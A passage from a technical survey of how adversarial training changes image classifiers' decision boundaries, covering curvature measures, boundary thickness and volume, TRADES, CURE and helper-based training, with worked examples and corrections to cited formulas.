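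The agreement extends to every smooth boundary. Paiton and colleagues solve F = 0 for one coordinate as a function g of the others, and compute the shape operator from the derivatives of g. If we first rotate the axes so that this coordinate runs along N, then g has zero slope at the point, and its second derivatives are, up to sign, those of F in the other n − 1 directions divided by |∇F|. These second derivatives form S without its row and column of zeros.

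(Anyone who implements the method with g should derive its second derivatives afresh. The expression that Paiton and colleagues print is not symmetric in its two indices, as second derivatives must be. The sphere can't expose this slip, because its mixed second derivatives are zero, and the faulty term vanishes if one rotates the axes first.)

The other formula in the table, from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, uses P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without normalising the gradient. This P is a projection only where the gradient has length 1. For example, on the parabola F = x₂ − x₁² = 0 at the point (1, 1), the gradient is (−2, 1), and the only nonzero entry of H is −2, in the top left corner. With the normalised gradient, the eigenvalues of S are −0.179 and 0, and 0.179 is the parabola's curvature at that point. With the unnormalised gradient, they are −11.6 and 0. Multiplying F by 1,000 doesn't move the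 parabola or change the normalised result, but it does change the unnormalised one.

The unnormalised formula is wrong, but it would not produce the errors reported for it on the sphere. When truncated to two digits, all nine match the errors produced by subtracting the single number |∇F|² from every entry of the identity matrix. The test code probably computed an inner product where the formula has an outer product.

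### Networks with kinks

A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so H is exactly zero inside every piece and undefined where pieces meet. The formula therefore gives zero curvature almost everywhere, even for a boundary that bends sharply from one piece to the next.

One remedy is to use smooth units. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch with exponential linear units, which follow an exponential curve for negative inputs, and report little effect on accuracy with or without an attack. Poole and colleagues used the smooth tanh function in untrained networks with random weights. They found boundary points by minimising F² from random inputs, and some principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers. Neither study's curvatures describe the boundary of an existing network with rectified linear units, because both measured smooth networks.

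Finite differences approximate the product of the Hessian with a direction z as the gradient at x + hz minus the gradient at x, divided by h. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) deliberately use a finite step h, because the curvature that matters for an attack is over a neighbourhood of the image, not at a single point.

The finite-difference step h needs to be longer than the network's linear pieces. Suppose a network approximates the parabola y = x² with straight pieces 0.1 wide, so that the slope changes by 0.2 at each crease. With h = 1, the step crosses ten creases and gives a second derivative of 2, which is correct. With h = 0.01, nine in ten steps cross no crease and give 0, while the rest cross one crease and give 20. A curvature computed from finite differences is therefore hard to interpret without the step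 size.

### Curvature of the loss

Paiton et al. and Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. both report less curvature after adversarial training, but they measured different things. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss at the test images rather than at boundary points. They averaged the results over 100 random images for a ResNet-18 and found that only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large.

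With two classes, it is easy to write down how the two curvatures are related. If p is the probability of the correct class, the Hessian of the usual loss is

p(1 − p) ∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p) H

The first term comes from the softmax alone and is present even if the boundary is flat. It lies entirely along the gradient, the direction that P removes from the shape operator. The second term contains the bending of F.

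Loss curvature can drop just because predictions become more confident, even if the boundary stays the same. For example, the classifier F = x₁ + 40x₂ has a flat boundary, so its boundary curvature is zero. At the class mean (1, 0.1), where F = 5, the curvature of its loss along the gradient is 10.6. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces this loss curvature to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ without moving the boundary.

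In practice, the direction of largest loss curvature lies close to the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.43 before they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. After fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue therefore mostly describes how the loss rises toward the boundary and is a poor measure of how the boundary itself curves.

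Loss curvature is still informative about distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shortest ℓ2 perturbation r* that changes the class, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the image:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, ν is the largest curvature of the loss, and c is the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the bound is close to 1 when ν is near zero and falls to 0.5 when ν is 4. This comparison holds g and c fixed, but training changes g, c and ν.

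They also fine-tuned a network with a penalty on loss curvature instead of adversarial examples. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for normal training and 43.7% for adversarial training. On a wider network, a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which is some evidence against gradient masking. So flattening the loss probably moved the boundary away from the images. The shape operator can be used to check whether it also flattened the boundary.

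### Boundary thickness

Analysing the Hessian of a large network takes a lot of computation. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) propose a measure that takes less, called boundary thickness. It uses only the network's output along straight segments, each joining two inputs that the network assigns to classes i and j. The thickness is the length of the part of a segment where the difference between the probabilities of i and j lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many segments.

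In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, α is 0 and β is 0.75, so the measure covers the stretch from the boundary to the point where class i leads by 75 percentage points. Each segment runs from a training image to an adversarial example found by a 20-step ℓ2 PGD attack targeting a randomly chosen class. They evaluated the network at 128 points on each of 320 segments. They used normalised pixel values, which makes lengths about five times as large as on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

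With these settings, a two-class linear classifier has a thickness of ln 7/‖w‖, or 1.946/‖w‖, along segments perpendicular to the boundary. For example, the classifier F = x₁ + 40x₂ has a thickness of 1.946/40.01 = 0.049. Multiplying its logits by 10 reduces the thickness to 0.0049 without moving the boundary. Adding a constant to F shifts the boundary but leaves the thickness unchanged, as long as the segments still span the whole stretch being measured. Unlike margin, which depends on where the boundary is, a linear classifier's thickness depends on how fast its confidence changes near the boundary.

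On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues first compared three ways of training without adversarial examples. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with labels blended to match, gave the thickest boundaries, followed by training with standard weight decay, which penalises large weights, and then training without weight decay. On every architecture tested, the three methods ranked in the same order for accuracy across 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise and blur.

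They then trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, varying one of five settings at a time: the initial learning rate, two penalties on the weights, early stopping, and cutout, which masks part of each image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between training and test. Average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. However, Yang and colleagues only approximated the margin, by measuring it along the direction of an attack. Several of the settings may also have made the networks less confident, which would thicken the boundary by itself. Rescaling each network's logits to the same average confidence before measuring thickness would help separate this effect from other causes of a thicker boundary.

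The measured thickness also depends on the choice of segments. Joining random pairs of training images from different classes takes less computation than running an attack, but most such segments cross the boundary at a slant. For the linear classifier above, the segment between the two class means gives a thickness of 0.39, eight times the value along a perpendicular segment. Yang and colleagues also found much larger values with random pairs on real networks, but the ranking of the three training methods stayed the same.

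Thickness can also miss repeated crossings. If the probability difference falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a segment, it lies between 0 and 0.75 on three-eighths of the segment. If it instead falls, rises and falls again between the same values at a steady rate, the share is still three-eighths, although the first crossing is three times closer to the image. Yang and colleagues give this kind of oscillation as a reason for using adversarial segments, since an attack tends to stop near the closest crossing. However, an attack of fixed length may no longer reach the other side when a defence has moved the boundary.

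### Boundary volume

A heavily folded boundary has more surface area than a smooth one in the same region. In an n-dimensional space, this area is an (n − 1)-dimensional volume. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates it from the share of points in a region that lie very close to the boundary.

The method uses a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. The points within ε of a surface form a thin tube whose volume is about 2ε times the size of the surface. The corrections to this estimate depend on curvature and start at order ε³. For a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions and ε = 0.1, they add only 0.3%. They can be much larger in high dimensions. For a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the tube's volume is 3.5 times the estimate even at ε = 0.001, because curvature in each of the surface's 3,071 directions adds to the total. A network's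 boundary bends much less in most directions, but ε still has to be very small. The paper uses values between 0.0003 and 0.003.

To estimate the tube's volume, the researchers draw 100,000 random points in a region and attack each with a single signed gradient step of length ε. The share of points whose class changes is proportional to the volume. A point can lie inside the tube even though the attack fails, so apart from sampling error the estimate is a lower bound. The paper proposes three regions:

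- The whole space of valid images. Results there were noisy, and the paper leaves them out of its main comparison.
- Boxes around the training images, extending 0.2 from the image in every pixel value (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10).
- Boxes of the same size around boundary points, found by binary search between two training images of different classes.

The experiments varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, from 0 to 50% in the last hidden layer. They used MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with ten networks for each setting. In convolutional networks, the volume around the training images reached a local minimum at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy, and the volume between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On Fashion MNIST,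 for instance, the volume around the training images kept falling as dropout rose, and accuracy was best where the volume between classes peaked, so more surface doesn't always mean a worse classifier. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so these results can't serve as a baseline for judging a defence.

A change in the boundary's volume also has more than one possible cause. If a flat boundary at a general angle to the pixel axes passes through a box that extends 0.2 around an image, moving the boundary from an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 to 0.19 from the image cuts its volume inside the box to about a quarter. Smoothing out folds without changing the distance could cause the same drop. The total also doesn't show which images ended up farther from the boundary, and a few could end up closer even though the volume falls.

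The attack measures the tube in ℓ∞, whereas Weyl's formula uses ℓ2. According to the paper, this only multiplies the result by a constant, because the ratio between the two distances hardly varies for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions. But a trained boundary is not randomly oriented, and a defence that changes how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels also changes the ratio, and with it the measured volume, even if the amount of surface stays the same. Repeating the measurement with an ℓ2 attack would avoid the problem but take more computation.

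## How adversarial training moves and flattens the class boundary

For most test images, an adversarially trained network's class boundary is several times farther away than a naturally trained network's, and it bends less. The extra distance follows fairly directly from the training objective, but the flattening doesn't, because the objective has no term for curvature. Researchers have argued over whether flatness causes robustness or only accompanies it.

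### The min-max objective

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at each image with the largest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximization finds an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the largest loss in the ball is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, then p is above one half everywhere in the ball, so no class boundary passes through the ball.

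Each training step approximates the inner maximum with PGD. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball and take seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, treating the perturbation as fixed. The best perturbation depends on the weights, but by Danskin's theorem this gradient still gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a network of rectified linear units under PGD, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

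Adversarial training works only as well as the attack it trains against. To check PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times for each of ten images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Training against a single gradient step worked much less well. At large perturbation budgets, the network overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to PGD, so its boundary was still close to the images.

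Adversarial training also requires a network with enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. A network that always predicts the same class has no class boundary, so no perturbation can change its prediction, but it also can't distinguish between classes.

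### A linear classifier under attack

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let F(x) = w·x + b, let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be a decreasing function φ of yF(x). By the dual-norm bound used for margins, the most that a perturbation of length ε can lower yF(x) is ε‖w‖′. So

max φ(yF(x + δ)) = φ(yF(x) − ε‖w‖′)

For a linear classifier, the worst attack of size ε lowers the score yF(x) by ε‖w‖′, where ‖w‖′ is the dual norm of the weights. In ℓ2, this attack is the perturbation −yεw/‖w‖, which moves a correctly classified point straight towards the boundary. The point stays correctly classified if its distance to the boundary, yF(x)/‖w‖′, exceeds ε.

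The subtraction works differently from weight decay, despite the resemblance. Halving w and b halves both yF(x) and ε‖w‖′, so the same points are still classified correctly under attack. Only rotating or shifting the boundary can change which points those are.

The two-feature classifier from the first section shows how far the boundary can turn. Its class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the noise has standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget ε, the score of a member of the first class is Gaussian with mean w₁ + 0.1w₂ − ε‖w‖ and standard deviation √(w₁² + 0.0025w₂²). Accuracy under attack depends only on the ratio of this mean to this standard deviation.

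For the natural weights (1, 40) and ε = 0.2, the mean falls from 5 to 5 − 0.2 × 40.01 = −3.00, while the standard deviation stays at 2.24. The accuracy drops from 98.7% to 9.0%, far worse than guessing. The weights that maximise the ratio are (1, 0.57). They give

(1 + 0.057 − 0.2 × 1.150)/1.0004 = 0.826

which corresponds to 79.6% accuracy under attack. Without an attack the accuracy is 85.5%. Training on the average loss finds the same line, given unlimited data. For a fixed standard deviation, the average of any decreasing loss falls as the mean score rises, so the best direction is again the one with the largest ratio.

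The table gives the best line for four budgets.

| ε | Best weights | Turn from the natural line | Distance from class mean to boundary | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Natural classifier under the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 40) | 0° | 0.125 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | (1, 20.1) | 1.4° | 0.150 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1 | (1, 2.66) | 19° | 0.446 | 89.5% | 83.5% | 67.2% |
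| 0.2 | (1, 0.57) | 59° | 0.92 | 85.5% | 79.6% | 9.0% |

Most of the turn happens once ε reaches about 0.1, which is how far each class mean lies from zero in the second feature. With a larger ε, an attacker can cancel the second feature. At ε = 0.2, the worst perturbation against the new line moves the first class's mean from (1, 0.1) to about (0.83, 0.001).

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two Gaussian classes whose means and noise the classifier has to estimate. Training against an ℓ2 attack leaves the estimated means correct but inflates the estimated noise by mixing it with noise of equal size in every direction. The classifier then treats a precise but fragile feature as unreliable. In both their model and the example above, the boundary becomes closer to perpendicular to the line between the class means as the attack budget grows.

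Clean accuracy fell by 13 percentage points with robust training here, but that depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues also describe two classes that many boundaries separate perfectly. Minimizing any standard loss on them produces a fragile boundary, while robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### TRADES and the boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

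robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of points that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the class boundary. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.2, the natural line has a natural error of 1.3% but a boundary error of about 90%. The robust line has a natural error of 14.5% and a boundary error of 5.9%.

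Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of the trade-off, in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into pieces of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the labels makes no natural errors, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a change of label. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also only 50%.

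Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

minimise the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) max L(f(x), f(x′)), where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) is the network's output, and 1/λ sets the weight of robustness. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean image and on the worst nearby image, without using the label. For more than two classes, implementations measure this difference with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. *THAT* (2021) points out that this choice has a weakness when there are many classes, because those with near-zero probability together dominate the sum.

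The attack inside TRADES cannot start from x′ = x, because the two outputs agree there, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to x before the first PGD step.

The TRADES paper varied 1/λ, the weight on the robustness term in its loss, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same change raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% under the same attack and 87.3% on clean images for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

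The second term can be low even if the boundary hasn't moved, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor also lowers it. The first term penalizes such shrinking because this reduces the correct class's probability, but milder shrinking is still possible.

Better evidence on distance comes from a 2018 competition on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The organisers scored each defence by the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbations that the five best attacks needed to fool it. The defences returned only labels, so there were no gradients to mask. The TRADES entry came first among about 2,000 submissions, with a mean distance 11.4% larger than the runner-up's. However, the competition compared TRADES with other defences, not with natural training.

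### How far the boundary moves

Paiton and colleagues applied their search along perpendicular directions to two ResNet-50s for CIFAR-10, one trained naturally and one trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Both networks correctly classified all 100 test images, ten per class.

At a perturbation length of 0.5 in the closest direction, they report an accuracy of 0% for the naturally trained network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. The second figure needs some care. It matches 72 of the 100 images multiplied by the network's clean accuracy of 90.83%, and the other entries in their results fit the same pattern. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of tested images that stay correct:

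| Length (ℓ2) | Natural, closest direction | Adversarial, closest direction | Natural, tenth direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 95 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88 | 11 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

The median distance in the closest direction was therefore between 0.1 and 0.25 after natural training and between 0.5 and 1 after adversarial training. (A sentence in the paper's abstract has the distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but its results show the opposite.)

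After adversarial training, the attack still found a boundary within 0.5, the budget used in training, for 28 of the 100 images. The true number could be higher, because an attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary. But overestimation could hardly account for the whole difference between the two networks unless the attack was far worse on the adversarially trained one.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16. The two naturally trained networks had boundaries at similar distances. With adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was somewhat farther away than the smaller one's, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between natural and adversarial training.

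Adversarial training can also move surfaces inside a network away from the data. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, trained networks in which a separate, purely linear part decides which units are on. Each unit therefore has a flat switching surface in input space, where it turns on or off, and the formula for the distance to a flat boundary is exact. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the median distance from the images to many of these surfaces was larger after adversarial training, and attacks pushed fewer images across them. When the researchers disabled the units with the most distant surfaces, the adversarially trained networks lost much of their accuracy, with and without an attack. Crossing one of these surfaces changes how the network computes its logits but not necessarily the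 class, so these results are evidence about the mechanism, not a measurement of the class boundary.

### Which directions gain distance

A boundary can move away from an image in one direction and closer in another, which a single distance per image doesn't show. In the two-feature example at ε = 0.2, the distance from the class mean to the line grows from 0.125 to 1.86 along the second, fragile feature and shrinks from 5 to 1.06 along the first, sturdy one.

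In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) split the input space of image classifiers into blocks of spatial frequencies, from low frequencies, which carry broad shapes, to high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They used DeepFool to find the shortest perturbation within each block that changed the predicted class. They tested naturally and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

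Distances were larger after adversarial training, and on all three datasets they grew most in the high frequencies. This is odd at first sight, because the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 had almost all their energy in the low frequencies. The boundary moved most in directions in which training had hardly perturbed the images. (DeepFool tends to overestimate distances more for naturally trained networks, so the real increases may be larger than the measured ones.)

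Their explanation is that a network builds boundaries only in directions that help it tell the classes apart, and that the boundary recedes in any direction the network stops using. They tested this without adversarial examples by removing the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a very distant boundary in the high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3% lower. Training an existing network on the filtered images for a few more epochs had the same effect on the boundary. So the boundary had been close in the high frequencies because the network used fine detail, most of which it didn't need.

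In one synthetic dataset, a small shift of the training points can make a network switch from one feature to another. Each point has 100 coordinates, two of which distinguish the classes. Along one, the classes sit at +ε and −ε, so a flat boundary separates them. Along the other, they alternate in layers 10 apart, so a boundary must cross back and forth. When ε was below 0.2, the trained networks relied on the layered feature and nearly ignored the simpler one. Above 0.5 they switched abruptly to the flat boundary, although accuracy was perfect in both cases. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose that adversarial training works similarly, because slightly moving the images makes some features useless to the network and removes the boundaries built on them.

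The change can also be quite local. In another experiment, the same researchers took a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and replaced 100 of its training images with adversarial versions carrying the correct labels. After further training, the boundary was much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbations. It had changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images, and the accuracy was still 90%. Measuring the distance only at the modified training images would greatly overestimate the effect on the whole network.

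### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lay across the boundary in each of 50 directions. They measured the variety of these classes by entropy, which is zero if the same class lies across the boundary in every direction and rises as the classes become more varied. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average entropy over all ten classes from 1.52 to 1.70. Entropy rose for eight classes, including deer (from 1.41 to 1.98) and cats (from 1.56 to 1.97), and fell for birds and ships.

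The effect was weaker in the WideResNet, where entropy rose for six classes and the average went from 1.59 to 1.66. With ten images per class and one trained network of each kind, a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Paiton and colleagues take the greater variety to mean that the nearest classes after adversarial training are less closely related in meaning to the image's own class. But the 50 perturbations are also longer in the adversarially trained network, so they reach a larger region, which may simply contain more classes. Counting the classes within a fixed distance would distinguish between these explanations.

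### Flatter boundaries

To study curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-18 further on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Comparing the same network before and after this training isolates the effect of the adversarial examples better than comparing two networks trained from scratch. They drew the class regions on planes through an image, each containing the direction perpendicular to the boundary and one random direction. After the extra training, the boundary was farther from the image and visibly straighter. These pictures are only suggestive, because a few planes with random directions can miss the most curved parts of the boundary.

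The loss also curved less at the test images after the extra adversarial training, which fits the attack results. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single gradient step and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the extra training, these rose to 61.0% and 56.9%, so the network was harder to fool and the 20-step attack was only slightly more effective than the single step. This is expected if the loss is nearly linear within that budget, because the first gradient then already points towards the worst perturbation.

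These results concern the loss, whose curvature can fall without any change in the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the boundary itself, at points around 50 test images. The boundary was flatter in the adversarially trained ResNet-50, both between an image and its adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The flattening was stronger close to the images, and stronger in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random ones. A smaller check on the WideResNet, with ten images, gave largely the same results.

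The decision boundaries of the naturally trained networks tended to have negative mean curvature near the images, so the wrong class's region bulged towards them. Adversarial training largely flattened these bulges.

A boundary can be nearly flat within a short distance of each image and still take a complicated route through the dataset as a whole. The flattening therefore need not contradict the sketch by Mądry and colleagues, in which a robust boundary has to curve around the balls. The sketch also starts from a straight line between the classes, whereas real naturally trained networks have curved boundaries very close to the images. The measured curvatures describe only the local shape. The failure of small networks to learn under attack is evidence that the overall shape is complicated.

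### Does flatness cause robustness?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that it does. If low curvature were only a by-product of adversarial training, they reason, then producing it in some other way should not make a network robust. They tested this with the curvature penalty from the previous section, a method called CURE, which adds this term to the ordinary loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector along the sign of the loss gradient, and h is a step that grows to 1.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale during the first five epochs. The penalty is small when the gradient hardly changes over this step. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes per image, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

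CURE came fairly close to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.4 points behind for the ResNet-18 in the previous section. For a WideResNet under 20-step PGD, CURE gave 41.4% accuracy and adversarial training 45.8%. On SVHN, with a larger budget, CURE gave 28.4%, adversarial training 33%, and normal training 0.9%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the accuracy of the CURE-trained CIFAR-10 WideResNet only to 41.1%, which adds to the evidence against gradient masking. These tests predate AutoAttack, which often lowers such figures further.

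The experiment is good evidence that a loss with a steadier gradient makes a network more robust, but weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary, because z lies close to the gradient. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, the cosine of the angle between z and the gradient is about 0.8. The penalty therefore mostly affects how the loss changes towards the boundary, while the boundary's curvature depends on the directions perpendicular to that. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that an estimate of the whole Hessian's size fell during training, so the boundary probably became flatter too, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a flatter boundary from that of a steadier gradient.

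Flatness alone is not enough. The natural line in the two-feature example has no curvature, yet its accuracy under attack is 9%. Flattening a bulge also does not, by itself, move the boundary farther from the image. A boundary that bulges toward the image curves away quickly on either side of the nearest point. If that point stays fixed, flattening the bulge brings the boundary closer to the image in those side directions, which gives an attacker more directions to choose from.

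Some of the flattening also follows from the boundary being farther from the image. If adversarial training only scaled the boundary up fivefold around an image, every distance would be five times as large and every curvature one fifth as large, but the shape would be the same. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary removes this effect, because the product doesn't change with scale. If the product also falls after adversarial training, the boundary has flattened more than the added distance explains.

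In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) adversarially trained networks while varying how sharply the activation function bends, measured by its largest second derivative. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when this value was between 4 and 10 and fell on either side, which suggests that less curvature is not always better. The pattern held for three training methods, two network sizes and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart, although the researchers trained only one network per setting.

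Yu and colleagues attribute the decline below 4 to units that are too close to linear for the network to fit the task, and the decline above 10 to a loss that curves more sharply with respect to the weights, not the pixels. They did not measure the class boundary, and a network whose units curve sharply can have a flat boundary near the images. Their result still shows that making a network's components smoother can reduce its robustness, so a defence that aims for low curvature everywhere may smooth the network too much.

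A more direct test would penalise only the boundary's curvature, using the part of the Hessian perpendicular to the gradient, and then measure the boundary's distance from the images with several minimum-norm attacks. If the boundary became flatter but stayed just as close to the images, that would suggest flatness accompanies robustness without causing it. If the boundary moved away, researchers would still have to check that the penalty had not also changed the gradient's length or the network's confidence.

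## When adversarial training overshoots or distorts the boundary

Adversarial training increases the margins of most test images, but it can also push the boundary much farther away than the budget requires, move it closer to some training images, or make it fold in between an image and the adversarial example made from it. These failures look different in measurements, and researchers have proposed different remedies.

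### Excessive margin

Suppose that, along one direction, all cats lie at 0, dogs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the perturbation budget ε is 0.2. A boundary at 0.25 gives every animal enough margin. A boundary at 0.6 gives the cats three times the margin they need but misclassifies a fifth of the dogs as cats.

The training objective does not limit the boundary to a distance of ε from the training images. The loss is −ln p, where p is the correct class's probability at the worst point in the ε-ball. Moving the boundary farther out raises p and so keeps lowering the loss, unless training images of another class counteract it. In thousands of dimensions, many directions contain few such images.

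*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) found that adversarial training enlarges the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion but attributes only part of the accuracy loss to excess margin. As a remedy, it proposes fine-tuning the network with guidance from a second, teacher network.

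Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds deliberately mislabelled images. If r is the adversarial perturbation of an image x, the helper example is x + 2r, and its label is the class that a naturally trained network predicts at x + r. In the example above, a cat with r = 0.2 gives a helper example at 0.4. If the naturally trained network predicts dog at 0.2, the helper example is labelled dog, and the loss is lower when the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

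Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10, without extra data, reaches 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% robust accuracy at 8/255. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture with standard adversarial training and got 82.92% and 46.74%. On CIFAR-100, however, they list 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for HAT, against 56.56% and 25.02% for standard adversarial training, so HAT's higher clean accuracy came with slightly less robustness. The HAT figures come from other publications with different training settings, so differences of a point or two may not be due to the helper examples.

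To look for excess margin, one can fix a set of directions, such as the shortest adversarial perturbations of the naturally trained network, and measure the distance to the decision boundary along each before and after adversarial training. A large increase is not always a fault. In the two-feature example, the distance along the fragile feature grew to about nine times the budget, yet no other line does better under that attack. A large distance is excessive only if a closer boundary would be just as robust and classify more clean images correctly.

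### Gaining margin at one image and losing it at another

A change to the weights moves the whole boundary, so it can help one image at the expense of another. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for how fast each image's margin changes during training. Let F be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image. If the weights θ change at the rate θ′, the margin grows at the speed

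(∇θF · θ′) / ‖∇ₓF‖′

with both gradients taken at x̂. The numerator is the rate at which F rises at x̂. Since F was zero there, a rise puts x̂ inside the correct class's region, and the boundary has to move outwards. Dividing by the dual norm of the input gradient turns the change in F into a distance, as in the formula for a flat boundary.

A change to the boundary can move it away from one image and towards another of the same class. For example, reducing the second weight of the natural classifier F = x₁ + 40x₂ from 40 to 39, a small step towards the robust line, rotates the boundary about the origin. The margin of the class mean (1, 0.1) rises from 0.1250 to 0.1256, while the margin of (−1, 0.1), a point in the same class that was already closer to the boundary, falls from 0.0750 to 0.0743.

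To see how often this happens in a real network, Xu and colleagues ran one step of adversarial training on one batch of CIFAR-10 images and computed the speed for every correctly classified image in the batch. They did this for two partly trained ResNet-18s, one trained naturally (85% clean accuracy, 0% robust accuracy) and one trained adversarially (75% and 42%). They used the FAB attack to find the nearest boundary points. They replaced batch normalisation because it gives a network slightly different boundaries in training and testing.

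Among images with margins under 8/255, 28.8% lost margin in the naturally trained network and 29.4% in the adversarially trained one, even though the update was computed on those images. These percentages are based on speeds at a single moment, and later updates may restore what an image loses. To look for the same conflict over a whole training run, one could record each image's margin at several checkpoints and count the images whose margin fell. The mean margin can rise even when some images lose margin.

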